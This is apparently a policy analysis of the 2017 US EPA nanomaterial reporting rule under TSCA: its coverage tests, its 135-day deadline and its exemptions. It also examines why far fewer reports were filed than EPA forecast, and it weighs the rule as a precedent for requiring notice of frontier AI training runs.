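# The US nanomaterial reporting rule as a precedent for notifying the government of frontier AI training runs

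## Background: chemicals law, nanomaterials and AI training runs

The US nanomaterial reporting rule requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about certain very fine materials that they make, import or process. It took effect in August 2017. EPA issued it under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, which Congress overhauled in 2016. The rule does not limit production, use or emissions, and a company that has filed its report does not need EPA's approval to go ahead. Since 2023, governments have adopted or proposed similar requirements for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to tell an official body about a large training run or a finished model.

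These duties raise the same question of what a government gains by requiring notice of an activity on which it has set no limits. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the nanomaterial rule, the agency will use the data to decide whether to take further action, which may only mean collecting more data. In the Federal Register (2017), the government's official journal, EPA added that it would evaluate each material "without a presumption of either harm or safety". EPA therefore requires notice first and decides about limits later, if at all. The benefit depends on how much companies know and what the agency can do with that information.

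### Why particle size matters

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Three gold atoms in a row span about one nanometre, according to *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes nanoscale materials as substances with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

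Size matters partly because smaller particles have more surface area for their volume. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of πd² and a volume of πd³/6, so its surface area per unit of volume is 6/d. A gram of material in particles 10 nanometres across therefore has a hundred times the surface area of a gram in particles 1,000 nanometres across. Solids react at their surfaces, so the finer powder tends to react more readily.

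That effect grows steadily as particles shrink, but other properties change qualitatively. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, in *What Is So Special about “Nano”?*, attributes such changes to quantum effects, which can govern how particles of this size behave and let scientists tune a property by choosing a particle's diameter. EPA (2017), in guidance on the reporting rule, gave the example of gold, which can turn from yellow to red or purple. Titanium dioxide, an opaque white pigment, becomes transparent in some nanoscale forms, though it stays white in others. Sunscreen makers use the transparent kind because it absorbs ultraviolet light without looking white on the skin.

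Toxicity can also change with particle size. GAO drew on 20 studies and found that some nanoscale particles were more toxic, and caused more inflammation, than larger particles of the same composition. In mice and rats, surface area seemed a better measure than mass for comparing the effects of titanium dioxide particles of different sizes. One study linked certain long carbon nanotubes, which resemble asbestos fibres, with inflammation in the abdomens of mice. The evidence was mixed, though. EPA told GAO that small particles may clump together, making it harder for them to reach deep lung tissue, and a result for one type of nanotube might not hold for another. Regulators in 2010 therefore had good reason to examine these materials one by one, but they had little data.

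### The TSCA Inventory

Under TSCA, EPA keeps a list, the TSCA Inventory, of the chemicals that companies make or process in the United States. A chemical on the list is legally "existing", and any other chemical is "new". The list started with about 62,000 substances that were already in commerce when EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979. Companies can generally make an existing chemical without telling EPA.

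Much therefore depends on whether two materials count as the same substance. TSCA defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains that the agency judges this by the types and number of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but their atoms sit in different lattices, so they are different substances. Particle size is not part of molecular identity, so EPA treats a coarse grain of titanium dioxide and a nanoparticle with the same crystal structure as one substance.

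GAO explained that because titanium dioxide is on the Inventory, its nanoscale versions are not new chemicals, despite their different properties and potentially different risks. The same would be true of nanoscale silver wherever TSCA governs it, since the particles are the same element as the ordinary metal. When a company sells silver as a pesticide, pesticide law applies instead. Fullerenes, which are spheres of carbon atoms, do count as new, because their atoms are arranged differently from those in the forms of carbon already listed. A listing also covers forms that nobody has yet made, so once a company starts producing a new substance in bulk and EPA adds it to the Inventory, the nanoscale form becomes an existing chemical too.

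Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, disputed this reading, arguing that an engineered nanomaterial should count as new unless its properties were demonstrably identical to those of the conventional substance. J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, had helped draft the first TSCA bill, according to the historian Creager's *To Test or Not to Test* (2021). In analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, he complained that under this approach the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials, let alone judge their hazards. Andrew Maynard, science adviser to the same nanotechnology project as Davies, objected that EPA was ignoring research on nanostructures that share a molecular identity.

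The wording of the statute and some thirty years of practice supported EPA's position. It was harder to answer Davies's point that, if the nanoscale form of a listed chemical needs no filing, the agency may never learn that anyone is making it. In 2009 EPA said it would reconsider, and it planned a rule that would have let it regulate nanoscale versions of listed chemicals in the same way as new chemicals. The 2017 rule is milder. It requires companies to report and keep records, but does not automatically trigger a review.

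### Two routes: section 5 and section 8(a)

Section 5 of TSCA requires a company to file a premanufacture notice (PMN) with EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the Inventory. EPA must review the notice and make a formal finding about the chemical's risk before the company may start. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, or has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must act, and it can prohibit or restrict the chemical. Often it lets the company proceed under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers or further tests. Section 5 can also apply to an existing chemical through a significant new use rule (SNUR), which names particular uses of the chemical. Anyone who plans one of those uses must file a notice and wait for EPA to review it.

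Section 8(a), codified under the title *Reporting and retention of information*, lets EPA demand such reports "as the Administrator may reasonably require" from companies that make or process a chemical, or propose to. The agency can ask about the chemical's identity, its uses and quantities, the number of workers exposed to it and any existing data on its health effects. Companies must report only what they know or can reasonably find out, and most small firms are exempt. Section 8(a) does not make companies wait while EPA reaches a decision, and it does not let EPA restrict a chemical.

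EPA chose this second route for nanoscale forms of listed chemicals. Its regular survey of industry was a poor substitute because companies answer it only every four years, and only for certain chemicals that they produce in quantities above 25,000 pounds, whereas the nanomaterial rule applies to any volume. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found more generally that rules based only on chemical identity or mass were often not enough to capture the relevant exposures and risks.

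The history of TSCA helps explain why even a bare reporting duty could seem worthwhile. Creager writes that the Act, as passed in 1976, let companies keep selling existing chemicals without providing any evidence about their toxicity. To require a test, EPA usually had to show first that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without the test. From 1976 through 2009 the agency issued rules requiring tests on only 200 chemicals on the market. In 2016 Congress gave EPA the power to order tests directly, without writing a rule each time. But Creager's account also gives reason not to expect much from reporting. The law's supporters had expected it to produce knowledge, but it led to what Creager calls "institutionalized ignorance", and companies routinely claimed confidentiality to keep health data from the public.

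### Notice, review and limit

The two sections of TSCA involve three separate duties. Notice is the duty to tell the government about an activity. Review is the duty to wait for the government's judgement before going ahead. A limit is a restriction the company must obey, such as a ban, a cap on quantity or a condition on use.

If a company makes transparent titanium dioxide for a coating and its product meets the rule's tests, it must send EPA a notice but do nothing more. A company with a new type of carbon nanotube must also send a notice, but EPA then reviews the nanotube and may impose limits. In 2008 EPA could not determine from one manufacturer's filings whether its nanotubes might harm human health. It allowed production under consent orders, which are binding agreements between the agency and a company. The orders required controls on exposure and release.

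A law can impose one of these duties without the others. A speed limit, for example, restricts drivers without requiring them to notify anyone of a journey. A section 5 review can find that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the company can then start without restrictions. The nanomaterial rule usually requires companies to report a new form months before they produce it, but EPA does not have to reach any decision in that time, so the early deadline does not amount to a review. Similarly, a law that requires an AI developer to report a training run is not a licensing law unless another provision makes the developer wait for an answer.

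### Frontier models and training runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. The first and usually longest stage adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text and other data. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, work through problems or use software tools, and some laws count these stages as part of the run.

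Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers usually define frontier models by training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in units that engineers call FLOP (floating-point operations). Common legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26. For the first stage of training, engineers often estimate the figure as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

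where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token, which many current designs do not, and later stages add to the total. Still, a developer can make a fair estimate from its plans before the run begins.

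After training, a developer may release the model to outsiders through a product or a paid API, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. It may also use the model internally, such as to write software or help with research. "Deployment" can refer to either release or internal use. People also use "pre-deployment notice" for both a report made before a training run and one made before a release, although these are different duties that may arise months apart.

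A developer that must notify the government before training does so while it can still change its plans. It can describe the intended compute, the data centre and its security measures, but it has no test results because the model does not yet exist. Notice before release lets officials see how the finished model performed in tests, but by then the developer may have used the model internally for some time, and thieves may have had a chance to copy it. A duty to notify before release also never applies to a model that the developer doesn't release. The nanomaterial rule requires a report on each new form before production starts, so notice before training is the closer counterpart.

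### Nanotechnology as a comparison for AI

People have looked to nanotechnology for lessons about AI before. In 2023 Andrew Maynard, the adviser who had criticised EPA's approach to the Inventory, published a commentary with his colleague Sean Dudley in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They summarised it in The Conversation, where they called nanotechnology the AI of its time. Around 2000 nanotechnology attracted heavy government investment, along with fears about jobs, health and the environment. It also had an extinction scenario, "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying machines convert everything on Earth into more of themselves.

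Maynard and Dudley think the field handled these worries well, and they credit broad participation. Government programmes brought researchers and companies together with activists and other people who had no technical background, and international bodies worked on shared standards. They argue that AI policy has relied too heavily on company chiefs and technical experts. Maynard took part in much of the work that the article praises, and the two do not test whether participation caused the good outcome. They discuss governance in general, not TSCA or a duty to report, so their comparison does not directly support a notification rule for AI training runs.

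## What the nanomaterial reporting rule requires

The rule applies to companies that make, import or process certain nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the TSCA Inventory. A company whose nanomaterial is not on the Inventory files a PMN instead. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) contains the rule's text, the agency's explanation and its replies to critics.

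### Which materials the rule covers

The rule covers a material if it is solid at 25 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, contains particles measuring 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, and is made or processed to obtain "unique and novel properties" that result from its size. A carbon nanotube can therefore qualify by its width even if it is thousands of nanometres long. Companies do not have to report a material if particles in this range make up less than 1% of its weight.

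EPA's draft excluded materials with only "trace amounts" of such particles. Companies asked for a number, and one suggested 10%. EPA chose 1% because many manufacturers already used that cut-off in the safety data sheets they prepare under workplace rules.

A cut-off by weight can miss many small particles. A sphere 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as a million spheres of the same material that are 10 nanometres across. If the small spheres made up 0.5% of the weight of a powder containing only these two sizes, they would outnumber the large ones by about 5,000 to one, but the powder would fall outside the rule. EPA acknowledged that very large particles can distort the result, but kept the test because weight is the most common measure and companies would have more data on it.

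Fine particles also tend to stick together, and EPA measures the clump rather than the particles inside it. Under EPA's guidance, a manufacturer does not have to report particles that are smaller than 100 nanometres when they form in a reactor but almost immediately gather into much larger clumps.

A property counts as "unique and novel" only if larger particles of the same substance lack it and the company makes the material at that size partly to obtain it. Gold nanoparticles produced for their red colour meet both conditions. A company that creates nanoscale particles by accident, as an impurity or by-product, usually has nothing to report, but it must report them if it knows that they help its product to work. EPA does not expect companies to investigate what every impurity does. One commenter pointed out that without the requirement for a unique and novel property, the rule would not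 distinguish new nanomaterials from traditional products that happen to contain very small particles.

EPA reads the phrase narrowly. Surface area, thermal conductivity and other properties that change steadily with particle size do not count. A company must report a pigment that adds blue tones to a resin only at the nanoscale, but not one that adds them at every particle size and does so more strongly at the nanoscale. Carbon black is black at any size, so its colour does not count. But nanoscale carbon black oxidised with nitric acid can absorb heavy metals, which larger particles cannot do, and that property does count.

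This reading leaves out some materials that may matter for health. In the animal studies that GAO reviewed, surface area seemed to be the better guide to the effects of titanium dioxide particles. Yet a company that makes a finer powder to gain surface area does not have to report it unless another property changes as a result and is also a reason for making the powder. EPA argued that changes in a material's performance generally come with changes in how it affects living things. That is a good reason to look at materials with novel properties, but it does not show that other materials are harmless.

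### When a new version needs its own report

A company that makes several nanoscale versions of one substance must report each "discrete form" separately. A new version can qualify as a discrete form because of its size and related properties, its shape or its coating.

A version qualifies by size only if it meets three conditions together. The company must have changed its process in order to alter the particles' size or properties. The average particle size must have shifted by more than seven times its standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around the average. Finally, at least one of the following properties must have shifted by more than seven times its own standard deviation:

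- specific surface area, the surface area per unit of mass or volume
- zeta potential, the electrical potential near the particle's surface
- dispersion stability, or how well a mixture of the particles in a liquid keeps its properties over time
- surface reactivity, or how readily the surface reacts with biological systems

EPA picked these four because they bear on health and safety. The wavelength of light a particle emits might matter more to a customer, but it is less useful for judging the hazard.

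EPA gave an example for surface area. A company measures one version at 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5. Seven deviations are 35, so a version that averages 85 is a new form if it also meets the other two conditions. (Strictly, the rule requires a change of more than seven deviations, and 85 is exactly seven away.)

Suppose the company reached that figure by adjusting its reactor to make finer particles, and the average diameter fell from 40 nanometres to 23.5, with a standard deviation of 2. The margin for size is then 14 nanometres, and the drop of 16.5 exceeds it. For spheres, surface area per gram is inversely proportional to diameter, so this drop would raise the figure from 50 to about 85. The company would have to file a new report, but not if the same change resulted from switching ingredients only to save money.

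The wide margin keeps ordinary variation between batches from triggering a report each time. EPA's draft had used a 10% change in average size. The final test depends on how consistent a company's own measurements are. In EPA's example, the company would reach the margin at 57 square metres per gram if the standard deviation were 1, and at 120 if it were 10. A company with an erratic process or imprecise instruments can therefore change its product much further before it has to report again.

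The rule sets no such numerical margin for shape or coating. Its examples of shapes include spheres, rods, needles, cages, hollow shells, trees and flowers. Several commenters called these distinctions unworkable because rods, needles and ellipsoids lie on a continuum. EPA replied that a shape counts only if the company engineered it to obtain a new property, and that natural variation does not count. Its guidance gives the example of gold particles, which resonate with light at one wavelength as spheres and at two as rods. Manufacturers can tune the rods' optical properties by changing their proportions, so they must report spheres and rods separately.

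A different coating creates a new form even if it covers the particle only in patches and the particle's other characteristics stay the same. Oxidising or neutralising the surface to clean or prepare it does not create a new form.

### The 135-day deadline

Companies that had made or processed a covered form in the three years before the rule took effect had until 14 August 2018 to report it. The duty to report new forms is permanent. A company must report at least 135 days before it starts to make or process a new form. If it decides to do so with less than 135 days to go, it must report within 30 days of deciding. In EPA's example, a company that decides on 1 July to begin production in less than 135 days must report by 31 July.

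The deadline therefore depends on when a company forms an intent to manufacture, which outsiders cannot observe. EPA's guidance defines that intent by actions that leave evidence. A company intends to manufacture once it has begun at least one step necessary for commercial production, such as scaling up from a pilot plant, signing a supply contract or making major changes to its equipment. EPA also suggests that a company document the facts if its schedule changes.

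*Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015), EPA's proposed version of the rule, explains the figure of 135 days. Section 8(a) covers anyone who "proposes" to make a chemical, and EPA treated a company as proposing production once it had formed the intent to produce. To estimate how early that happens, EPA examined 1,723 premanufacture notices (PMNs) from fiscal years 2009 to 2011. A company that has filed a PMN must notify EPA again within 30 days after production starts. This second notice arrived within 45 days of the end of the 90-day review for only 16% of the PMNs. EPA concluded that in the other 84% of cases the company had formed its intent at least 135 days (90 plus 45) before production.

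The number estimates how far ahead companies plan, not how long EPA needs to read a report. The estimate is weak because the law required every company in the sample to file at least 90 days before production. Those companies might have started sooner without the wait, and makers of nanoscale forms of listed chemicals have no wait. EPA also used the day it received the second notice as the start of production. That notice could arrive up to 30 days after production began, so some companies in the 84% may have started less than 135 days after filing.

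Several commenters supported the deadline because it would give EPA time to spot a problem and act. Others said it amounted to new-chemical review and asked whether they would have to wait the full 135 days before starting. EPA answered in the final rule that they would not, and under its guidance a company can start at any time after it has reported. If the agency wants more information or a restriction, it has to take separate action under TSCA.

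A company that moves quickly may be able to report after production begins. If it decided to produce on 1 July, began on 15 July and reported on 31 July, it would seem to comply with the wording of the rule. In its guidance, EPA assumes that the report comes before production and urges companies that decide late to file as soon as possible, but the 30-day provision does not expressly require either. The 135-day period gives EPA advance notice only when companies plan far ahead.

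### What the report contains

Companies file electronically. For each discrete form they must give:

- its chemical identity, particle size, shape and surface modifications
- its impurities and by-products
- how much they expect to make, at most, in any 12-month period during the first three years
- its uses, and the amount for each
- detailed information on how they make or process it
- how many workers it may expose, during which tasks and for how long, and any exposure of consumers or the general public
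- how much of it they release, and whether directly into the environment or into control equipment
- protective equipment, warning labels and training
- existing information on its effects on health and the environment

The form itself is more detailed, covering dozens of physical properties, from melting temperature to mobility through soil, according to EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, which the agency prepared in 2024 to renew its approval to collect the data. The form also covers why the company chose its protective equipment and how it disposes of used gloves and respirator cartridges. EPA estimates that one report takes about 107 hours. Companies can claim that information in the report is confidential.

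A company must report only what it knows or can reasonably find out, which includes information held anywhere in the company and what a similar company could be expected to know. Section 8(a) does not allow EPA to require new tests, so a manufacturer that has no toxicity data can leave that part unanswered and still comply.

The same limit applies when a company works out whether it has to report at all. If neither its records nor reasonable inquiries show that it is making a discrete form, it has no obligation. Many of the relevant measurements are not routine, and commenters complained that some properties are hard to measure reliably. EPA replied that nobody has to measure them, which eased the burden but weakened the rule. A company that has never measured the zeta potential or surface area of its particles has less reason to report a new form than a competitor that has, and it may prefer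 not to measure them.

Companies report each discrete form of a material once, and only a new discrete form requires another report. They do not have to tell EPA if production grows tenfold or if a material first sold for industrial coatings later goes into consumer goods. When EPA proposed the rule, it asked for comments on a possible later rule that would require regular updates, perhaps every four years, but the 2017 rule does not require them.

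### Who must report and who is exempt

The duty to report extends along the supply chain. If a manufacturer sells gold nanoparticles in an emulsion to ten companies that process it further, all ten must also report the gold. Companies that use the emulsion without changing it do not have to report. Processors objected that they often do not know the size of the particles in their ingredients. EPA expects them to ask their suppliers, but the suppliers do not have to answer. A processor does not have to test the material, even if it cannot reasonably find out any other way. The agency wanted reports from processors because they can often describe in more detail how people use a material and how its properties change along the supply chain.

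The rule has no minimum production volume, but it exempts companies that make or process a substance only in small quantities and solely for research and development. "Small" means no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, so there is no fixed limit. A company can sell the material to other researchers at a profit and still be exempt. The exemption depends on how the substance is used, not on the type of company, so a research firm that sells a nanomaterial for industrial use must report it.

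Companies are also exempt if their annual sales, combined with those of any parent company, are below $11 million. EPA had proposed $4 million, a figure from the 1980s, and raised it to account for inflation. It left out a test based on production volume, which other TSCA reporting rules use, because nanomaterials are usually low-volume products. At least 170 of the more than 200 nanomaterials EPA had reviewed had volumes below 22,000 pounds. EPA (2020) later updated its general definition of a small manufacturer, and EHS Daily Advisor gives the main sales limit in the new definition as $120 million. The limit for nanomaterials is still $11 million because their rule has its own definition.

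Companies also do not have to report nanoscale films on a surface, or substances that dissolve completely in water into ions smaller than a nanometre. The rule exempts DNA, proteins, viruses and several other biological materials because their properties come from their sequence, shape or complex structure rather than their size. TSCA does not cover pesticides, food, drugs or cosmetics, so the rule does not apply to titanium dioxide made for sunscreen, though it may apply to the same particles in paint.

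To avoid duplicate paperwork, EPA also exempts a company that has submitted the substance for section 5 review since 2005, unless the company later makes a new discrete form of it. A competitor that makes the same material must still report.

EPA had also planned to exempt zinc oxide and nanoclays because it thought scientists understood them well enough. Makers of carbon black, silica, titanium dioxide, nanosilver and nanocellulose then asked for exemptions too. When EPA considered these requests, it decided that it had given too much weight to the evidence on zinc oxide and nanoclays, and it exempted none of these materials. It reasoned that data on a substance as a whole may not apply to each of its nanoscale forms, and it wanted to learn about those forms.

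### What the rule leaves out

EPA does not have to approve or restrict a material, even after receiving a complete report. It presumes the material is neither harmful nor safe, and it can decide not to act if the data suggest low risk.

The rule does not create a public register either. EPA publishes the non-confidential parts of the reports in ChemView, its online database of chemicals, but said that it would not use the reports to publish an inventory of nanoscale substances. The public has no official list of the nanomaterials on the American market.

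### Is particle size a matter for TSCA?

Several commenters argued that EPA had no power to issue the rule because TSCA regulates chemical substances, and a different particle size does not make a different substance. EPA could hardly dispute the point about particle size, since it had relied on it in 2008 to treat nanoscale forms of listed chemicals as existing chemicals.

Section 8(a) lets EPA demand such reports about a chemical as it "may reasonably require", so the agency's reply did not depend on nanoscale forms being separate substances. EPA wanted to know whether chemicals behave differently at the nanoscale in ways that matter for health and safety, and it considered asking about their different forms a reasonable way to find out. On this view, a company that reports nanoscale titanium dioxide gives EPA more detail about titanium dioxide.

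Commenters also objected to particular questions on the form, such as those about particle shape and engineering controls, because section 8(a) does not list those topics. EPA regards the list as a set of examples, and argued that Congress would have placed it among the section's other limits if it had meant it as one. EPA also tried, less convincingly, to match each question to a listed topic. It compared particle size to molecular structure, although it had long held that size is not part of a substance's molecular identity.

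The main reply, which is stronger, is that a government can reasonably ask how a company makes a listed chemical without claiming that each version is a new chemical. This argument supports only a duty to report, and doesn't justify EPA subjecting nanoscale forms to the review that new chemicals receive.

### Origin and current status

EPA worked on the rule for more than a decade, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2017) blamed the slow progress on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. EPA first tried a voluntary programme, which ran from January 2008 to December 2009 and left large gaps in the agency's knowledge. It proposed the mandatory rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017. Industry then sought the rule's repeal, or at least a delay until EPA had explained how to comply (Grayson 2017, *Nanomaterial Reporting Rule Update*).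 EPA postponed the effective date from 12 May to 14 August 2017, saying that guidance would help companies file complete and accurate reports (Goldberg Segalla, *EPA Postpones Effective Date for TSCA Nanomaterial Reporting Rule*). It published the final guidance on the day the rule took effect, and *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (Marrapese and Sayre 2018) described it as improved.

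The rule was still in force on 13 August 2026. eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, the government's online text of the regulation, was current to that date and listed no amendment since January 2017. It still had the placeholder "7710-xx" in place of the reporting form's number.

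## What nanomaterial reporting has produced

Before EPA made reporting compulsory, it asked companies to volunteer information through its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which opened in January 2008 and had two parts. In the Basic Program, companies sent EPA what they already knew about the nanomaterials they made, imported, processed or used. In the In-Depth Program, they would sponsor new tests on a few representative materials. EPA wrote to, phoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to recruit participants, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

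By the deadline in July 2008, 16 companies and trade associations had described 91 materials. By 8 December, 29 participants had described 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to take part. Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, all of them with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". A similar British scheme received 11 submissions in about two years.

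Most submissions to the Basic Program covered a material's physical properties, its uses and the precautions for handling it. Very few included studies of the material's toxicity or what happens to it in the environment. Many of the materials existed only for research and development.

### How much the voluntary programme missed

To judge what was missing, EPA needed a list of the nanomaterials on the American market. It knew of no comprehensive one, so it assembled a rough substitute from two databases. The company Nanowerk catalogued nanomaterials that suppliers offered for sale, and the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, listed consumer products whose makers seemed to claim they contained nanomaterials. EPA excluded materials that TSCA would treat as new. It counted a chemical as commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five forms of it or if at least one consumer product appeared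 to contain it.

This exercise, which also drew on the submissions, yielded a list of 91 chemicals on the TSCA Inventory that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, only 15 as commercial products rather than research materials. The other 63, or about two-thirds, were unreported. When EPA counted individual materials instead of chemicals, it estimated that about 90% were unreported.

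The 90% figure is only a rough guide. Neither database checked what a product contained. Both included goods that TSCA does not cover, such as cosmetics, and EPA did not remove foreign suppliers. These choices would make the gap look too large. But both databases also missed some suppliers and products, which would make the gap look too small.

At the halfway point, EPA called the programme a success but acknowledged the gaps. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had disputed EPA's reading of the Inventory, was more critical. It stressed in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the agency had limited information on a small fraction of the materials in use or development.

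The programme's one practical result beyond data was to help EPA find several companies that should have filed new-chemical paperwork for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. EPA followed up with them. The reporting itself set no limits, and it led to a review only because section 5 already required one. EPA had no such duty to enforce for nanoscale forms of listed chemicals, and said it would consider a mandatory rule under section 8(a) to fill the gaps.

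### What EPA expected and what it received

When EPA issued the nanomaterial reporting rule in 2017, it expected companies to spend about 360,000 hours on it in the first year, when they had to report materials already in production, and 40,100 hours in each later year. It estimated the cost to industry at $27.8 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that.

These hours can be converted into an approximate number of reports. In 2020 EPA estimated that a company new to the rule would need about 141 hours to file one report, and that its own staff would spend about 6.4 hours on each. If the same figures applied in 2017, then

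360,000 company hours ÷ 141 ≈ 2,550 reports in the first year.

EPA's forecast of 16,300 hours for its own staff in that year, divided by 6.4, gives almost the same number.

The 2020 figures come from a request to the White House budget office, whose approval federal agencies need to collect information from the public. In that request EPA forecast the number of reports directly. It assumed that 165 manufacturers would each file 0.52 reports a year on average, and that 199 processors would each file one:

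165 × 0.52 + 199 × 1 ≈ 285 reports a year, or 855 over three years.

Between September 2020 and August 2023, EPA received 27 reports, 3.2% of the number it had forecast. Only 37 companies, manufacturers and processors combined, had filed since 2017. EPA had assumed that 199 different processors would file each year, or almost 600 over three years, in addition to the manufacturers.

When EPA renewed its approval in 2024, it based a new forecast on these results. Thirty-seven companies over seven years is about 5.3 a year, and 27 reports over three years is nine a year, so EPA expected 5.3 companies a year to file 1.7 reports each. The expected burden on industry fell from 40,090 hours a year to 959, or 98%.

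Even the lower figure seems to contain a small mistake. In 2020 EPA estimated that a manufacturer would spend 71 hours a year filling in the form. This was 0.52 of the 136.6 hours that one form takes, because each manufacturer would file only about one form every two years. In 2024 EPA averaged the 71 hours with the full 136.6 hours for a processor and treated the result as the time needed for one report. This mistake accounts for most of the drop from 141 hours a report to about 107. At 141 hours each, nine reports would take about 1,270 hours a year.

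EPA also gives a running count to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that publishes regular updates on nanomaterial safety. The count was 78 in May 2021 (OECD, 2021). The next three rows of the table below come from OECD (2023), OECD (2024) and a law firm's summary, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025). The last row comes from OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026).

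| Period | New notifications | Total | Materials newly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 to September 2020 | 77 | 77 | Mostly metals and metal oxides |
| September 2020 to May 2021 | 1 | 78 | Not given |
| June 2021 to June 2022 | 7 | 85 | Amorphous silica |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 2 | 87 | Metal oxides |
| June 2023 to May 2024 | 2 | 89 | Metal oxides |
| June 2024 to May 2025 | 1 | 90 | A multi-walled carbon nanotube |

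The 77 in the first row is the May 2021 total minus the one notification that arrived after September 2020. Even if all 77 had come in the first year, they would be 3% of the 2,550 reports EPA's forecast implied.

EPA received ten notifications between September 2020 and June 2023 according to the OECD updates, but 27 reports up to August 2023 according to its 2024 renewal. The OECD updates count nanoscale substances that met the reporting criteria, whereas the renewal counts submissions. Several companies may have reported the same substance, or some may have filed when they did not need to. EPA does not explain the difference. Even if all 27 reports were added to the earlier 77 notifications, the total by August 2023 would be only 104.

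The mandatory rule has therefore drawn fewer notifications in eight years than the number of materials reported to the voluntary programme in one year. The comparison is slightly biased against the rule, because the voluntary reports also covered research materials and at least 18 potentially new chemicals, neither of which the rule usually covers. Companies also did not have to resubmit information they had already given EPA through the voluntary programme.

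### Why companies filed so few reports

Part of the answer is that EPA forecast badly. It described its 2017 estimate as conservative, which in a cost analysis usually means erring on the high side. Its 2020 estimate of 40,089 hours a year was almost identical to the figure it had given in 2017 for later years, although by then it had three years of results. EPA later acknowledged that it had used expected rather than actual submissions, and said this accounted for almost all of the cut in 2024.

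That explains the error in the estimate, but not why so few companies filed. EPA had some reason to expect many reports, because in 2009 it had found 1,332 nanoscale versions of listed chemicals in the Nanowerk database alone. Many were probably research materials or made to order, and some suppliers were foreign, so the number that companies had to report could have been far lower. Companies may also have sold the materials without reporting them.

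In its updates to the OECD, EPA points to the exemptions for materials already submitted as new chemicals and for those without unique and novel properties. These exemptions surely reduce the total, but they were in the rule when EPA made its forecasts, so they can explain the shortfall only if EPA misjudged how many materials they would remove.

It may have done so for novel properties. EPA's final guidance, issued seven months after the 2017 forecast, took a narrow view of which properties count. This could help explain why that forecast was too high, but the guidance was almost three years old when EPA made its second forecast.

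Companies may also have created few new forms after the August 2018 deadline for existing materials, especially as a change in particle size has to be very large to count as a new form. The timing of the notifications is consistent with this, since 77 of the 90 arrived in the first three years. But it cannot explain the low number at the start, when companies had to report forms they were already making.

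Companies may also have had reportable materials and not reported them. Some of this would be legal, since nobody has to measure particles to find out whether the rule applies. Other companies may have misread the rule. Marrapese and Sayre, lawyers who advise companies on it, wrote after the guidance came out that whether a company needed to report was "still not straightforward". Yet EPA estimated that a new processor would need only 49 minutes to learn the rule and set up procedures to comply with it.

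EPA has found the distinctions difficult too. Its unresolved regulatory challenges, according to OECD, include how to tell different forms of the same substance apart and how to separate new nanomaterials from products that have been on sale for decades or centuries. If the regulator has no settled method, two honest companies with similar products could reach different conclusions. The voluntary programme had already revealed that some companies had not filed the required notices for new chemicals, an older duty that is easier to understand.

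The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because exempt companies and companies that break the rule both file nothing. EPA could test the explanations most directly by inspecting a random sample of companies that sell or process very fine powders. Their records would show how many were exempt, how many had never measured their particles and how many should have reported.

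EPA could also check whether the processors listed in manufacturers' reports had themselves reported, because the form includes an overview of all the workplaces that make, process or use a manufacturer's material. EPA had expected processors to supply about 70% of reports (199 of 285), but its published totals do not separate them from manufacturers. If almost none of the 37 companies were processors, the most likely cause would be that information is not passed down the supply chain. If both groups fell short by the same proportion, poor forecasting or broad exemptions would be more plausible.

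A third check would be to repeat the 2009 market comparison with current product lists, this time leaving out materials that the rule exempts. EPA could also have required companies that rely on an exemption to say so in a line or two, so that it could distinguish them from companies that simply had not reported.

The number of reports can understate what the rule cost industry, because EPA's totals leave out companies that studied the rule, asked their suppliers and concluded that they had nothing to report. The 2024 estimate also covers only companies that file.

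### What EPA did with the reports

On the renewal form, agencies are asked to state how they have actually used the information they collected. In 2024, seven years after the rule took effect, EPA mostly described future uses. It wrote that its scientists "will" use the data to help determine whether nanomaterials present risks, and that it "may" use the data to decide which materials are a low priority. Much of the wording is the same as in the 2020 request. EPA gave no example of a material that it had assessed, tested or restricted because of a report.

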